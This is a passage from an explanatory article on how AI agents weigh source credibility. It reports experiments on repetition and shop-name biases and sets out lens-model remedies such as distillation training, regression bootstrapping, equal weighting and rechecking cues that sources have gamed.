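Schuster and colleagues first tried to reduce the effect of repetition with a prompt. It told the models to assess the credibility of the sources behind each answer and not to let simple repetition influence their choice. This weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the models' original ranking of sources. The prompt made less difference when two different accounts made the same claim, which is reasonable because a second account can be real evidence.

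They then trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer with and without repetition. The method uses two copies of the language model, a teacher that stays fixed and a student that learns:

1. The teacher sees two conflicting tables, each once, and gives a probability for each answer.
2. The student sees the same conflict with one of the tables repeated.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
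4. The student also sees the version without repetition, so that training doesn't change its other preferences.

The quantity that training minimises is

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. Training used newspapers and private individuals as sources, and the test used government agencies and social media users. The results below are averages over seven training runs and include the effect of a prompt to consider credibility.

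| Conflict | Preference for the government without repetition (points) | Shift caused by repeating the other side (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Government against an unnamed source | 29.6 before, 21.5 after | 45.9 before, 9.6 after |
| Government against a social media user | 3.4 before, 9.1 after | 33.2 before, 7.2 after |

The shift fell by 79% in the first conflict and 78% in the second. The model also kept 72.5% of its preference for the government over an unnamed source. Repetition had reversed both preferences before training, but afterwards the government stayed ahead by about 12 points in the first conflict and 2 in the second.

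The student learns the teacher's preferences whether or not they are justified, so this training can't correct a bad ranking of sources. Schuster and colleagues tested it on only one small model, with exact copies, and they acknowledge that deleting duplicates would have worked just as well in their experiment. Real web pages are harder to deduplicate because people reword what they copy, and a program that ignores sources when deleting duplicates may discard the copy from the more credible source.

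### Invalid cues: assumptions about a shop

Song and colleagues found that supplying a missing price weakened agents' preference for particular shops. The price is often unavailable, so they also tried two prompts.

The first prompt stated that a listing's web address has no relation to the product's price. Across five language models, it changed how often the preferred shop was chosen by at most 1.3 points. The second prompt stated that the other shop usually has cheap products, and it reduced how often the preferred shop was chosen by 7 to 23 points. The second prompt works by adding an opposite assumption, which may be false, and its writer must already know which shop the agent avoids.

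Song and colleagues also showed how training can create such a preference. They trained three language models on 5,000 pairs of products labelled with invented shops. The correct choice was always the product that better met the request, but in 80% of pairs that product carried one particular shop's name. When the models later chose between two equally good products, they picked that shop's product 70% to 75% of the time. The name added nothing to the product text in these pairs, so the models should have given it no weight, just as an agent should give no weight to a booking site's reputation when it can read the listing.

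When each shop had the better product in half of the training pairs, no preference developed, and existing preferences shrank. Before training, the three models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress 54% to 63% of the time when the products were equally good. Balanced training reduced this to between 50% and 52%. When Amazon had the better product in only 20% of the training pairs, the models chose it only 18% to 25% of the time, which is a new bias against Amazon.

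After balanced training, an agent that has learned to ignore shop names will also ignore them when a listing has no price and reputation is the best cue available. Hiding web addresses from the agent has the same drawback.

### Inconsistency: replacing the judge with a regression

Averaging repeated runs removes only random noise. A stronger remedy is to replace the agent with a regression of its judgments. An evaluator collects the agent's ratings of many sources, fits a regression of the ratings on the cues, and uses the regression's predictions from then on. The evaluator doesn't need to know how reliable any source is, because the regression copies how the agent weights the cues, without the agent's inconsistency.

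Psychologists call this bootstrapping, which is different from bootstrapping in statistics. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, people's average achievement was 0.55, and the estimated achievement of their regressions (G·R_e) was 0.64. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) reports an average gain of 0.07 over 52 tasks in which people got no feedback. It counts 42 of the tasks as gains, but its rounded results show 35 gains, 6 ties and 11 losses. The largest loss was 0.19, on a task in which students estimated IQ from inkblot tests.

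The lens model equation shows when replacement helps. Subtracting achievement from G·R_e gives

gain = G·R_e·(1 − R_s) − C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

The first term is the benefit of perfect consistency. The second is the loss of valid information that the judge used but the regression doesn't capture. For agent B, whose consistency is 0.40, replacement helps unless residual agreement (C) exceeds 0.59. For agent A, which is much more consistent, replacement does harm once C is just above 0.10.

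This fits the results for experts, whose judgments tend to have a higher C. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, replacing experts gained only 0.01, compared with 0.11 for novices. Kaufmann and Wittmann found gains of 0.03 for experts and 0.12 for novices.

For a language model that repeats itself almost perfectly, the regression's main benefit is that it removes the influence of wording, text order and unlisted cues. In the version of agent B with several causes of inconsistency, unlimited averaging could raise achievement only to 0.38, while replacing the agent with the regression would raise it to 0.67 if C is zero. The evaluator needs enough cases to fit the weights accurately, because with 50 websites, errors in the weights would limit achievement to about 0.58.

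Losing unlisted cues matters most in unusual cases. Suppose the local resident's site shows a photograph of a notice that the ferry is in dry dock. An agent that reads the page can use the notice, but a regression on name, record and writing style can't. An evaluator who uses a regression should therefore let the agent flag such cases for a check. The regression also keeps any bad weights the agent had, and if G is negative, it will be wrong more consistently than the agent was.

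### Equal weights

If the evaluator knows which cues are valid but not how valid, a simple alternative is to standardise the cues, reverse any that fall as reliability rises, and add them up. The psychologists Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan argued for this kind of equal weighting in 1974, and Karelaia and Hogarth consider it a good default.

In the website example, the best weights were 0.6 for track record and 0.3 for the official label. Giving both a weight of 1 and leaving out polish produces

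G = (0.6×1 + 0.3×1) / (0.67×√2) = 0.95

Achievement is then 0.95 × 0.67 = 0.64, compared with 0.67 for the best weights and 0.27 for agents A and B. If the two cues correlate at 0.5, G rises to 0.98, because correlated cues can partly stand in for each other.

The choice of cues matters much more than their exact weights. Adding eight worthless, uncorrelated cues with equal weights would lower G from 0.95 to 0.42. Equal weighting also works only if the evaluator knows each cue's direction, which can change. Laubrock's results suggest that some signs of AI writing point one way in news articles and the other way in chat messages, so an evaluator has to recheck the directions for each kind of text.

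### When the environment changes or sources copy the cues

Any fixed set of weights can become outdated. If the correlation between official labels and records falls from 0.9 to 0.3, so does G for the earlier agent that looks only at those labels. A regression fitted to the agent's old ratings will fail in the same way, and measuring the agent's consistency will not reveal the problem.

The people behind a source may also change it to get the agent's attention. Suppose half of all sites are reliable, and that 80% of reliable sites and 20% of unreliable ones link to an original document. A site with a link is then reliable 80% of the time. Suppose the people running unreliable sites notice that agents reward links, and the share of those sites with a link rises from 20% to 50%. If the reliable sites stay the same, the figure falls to 62%. Once 80% of unreliable sites have links, it is 50%,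 and a link no longer helps the agent tell reliable sites from unreliable ones.

Fixed formulas are especially easy to exploit, since anyone who works out the weights knows which cues to imitate. *What Counts as Evidence?* warns that people who know what language models are sensitive to could steer them with selective evidence or misleading descriptions of sources.

Cues stay useful longest when they are harder for an unreliable source to produce than for a reliable one. Polished prose takes almost no effort, but a long record of correct reports is much harder to fake if someone else keeps the log, because the source has to be right. A source can still build up a good record and then exploit it, so an evaluator should keep checking a random sample of sources, including rejected ones, and recalculate each cue's validity from recent outcomes. If validity has fallen, refitting the weights may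 help, but a cue that every source has copied needs replacing.

### Cues too weak to support a good judgment

When C is zero, achievement can't exceed predictability (R_e). If R_e is 0.3, even a judge with perfect weights and consistency has a typical error only 5% smaller than that of someone who rates every source as average. Better prompts, training and averaging can't raise that limit, because the cues don't contain the missing information.

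A low R_e may only mean that the evaluator missed a good cue or an interaction between cues. The first step is therefore to add candidate cues and interactions to the regression and test it on new sites.

If R_e stays low, the agent needs better evidence, such as a longer track record. In the earlier example of sites that are right 60% or 90% of the time, the results of ten checked reports correlate with a site's accuracy much more closely than the result of one does, and weighing that one result more carefully can't close the gap.

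The other option is to check each claim directly, for example by calling the ferry operator. Suppose, as before, that sources are right 70% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points between them, and that checking is worthwhile for any source that is right less than 90% of the time. With an R_e of 0.3, the best estimates from the cues have a standard deviation of only 6 points, so fewer than one source in a thousand would be estimated above 90%. The agent should therefore check practically everything, regardless of the cues.

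Better evidence may also improve consistency. Across 45 of Karelaia and Hogarth's field environments, people tended to judge more consistently (higher R_s) where the cues predicted the outcome better (higher R_e), with a correlation of 0.52. It is unknown whether agents behave the same way.

### From symptom to remedy

An evaluator should check the sign of G before trying to improve consistency, because greater consistency lowers the achievement of an agent that uses valid cues backwards.

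| Symptom | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Low or negative G | Compare the agent's weights with cue validity on new sites | Explain the true relations, or have the agent report each cue and combine the reports with fitted weights |
| The agent recognises the better record but doesn't follow it | Swap the records and change nothing else | Restate the records and add a weighting rule, then test the effect on other cues |
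| Repetition changes the choice | Repeat a report from the same source | Remove duplicates, or train the agent to answer as it would without them |
| A name outweighs the content | Swap the names, then supply any missing facts | Supply the facts where possible, or balance the training data |
| Low R_s, and identical prompts get different ratings | Correlate repeated runs | Average the runs |
| Low R_s, but repeated ratings agree | Vary wording and order, add interactions, and inspect C | If C is near zero, use a regression or equal weights; if C is positive, find the missing cue |
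| G falls over time | Recalculate cue validity from recent outcomes | Refit the weights, and replace cues that unreliable sources have copied |
| Low R_e | Add cues and interactions, and test on new sites | Collect longer records or new evidence, or check claims directly |
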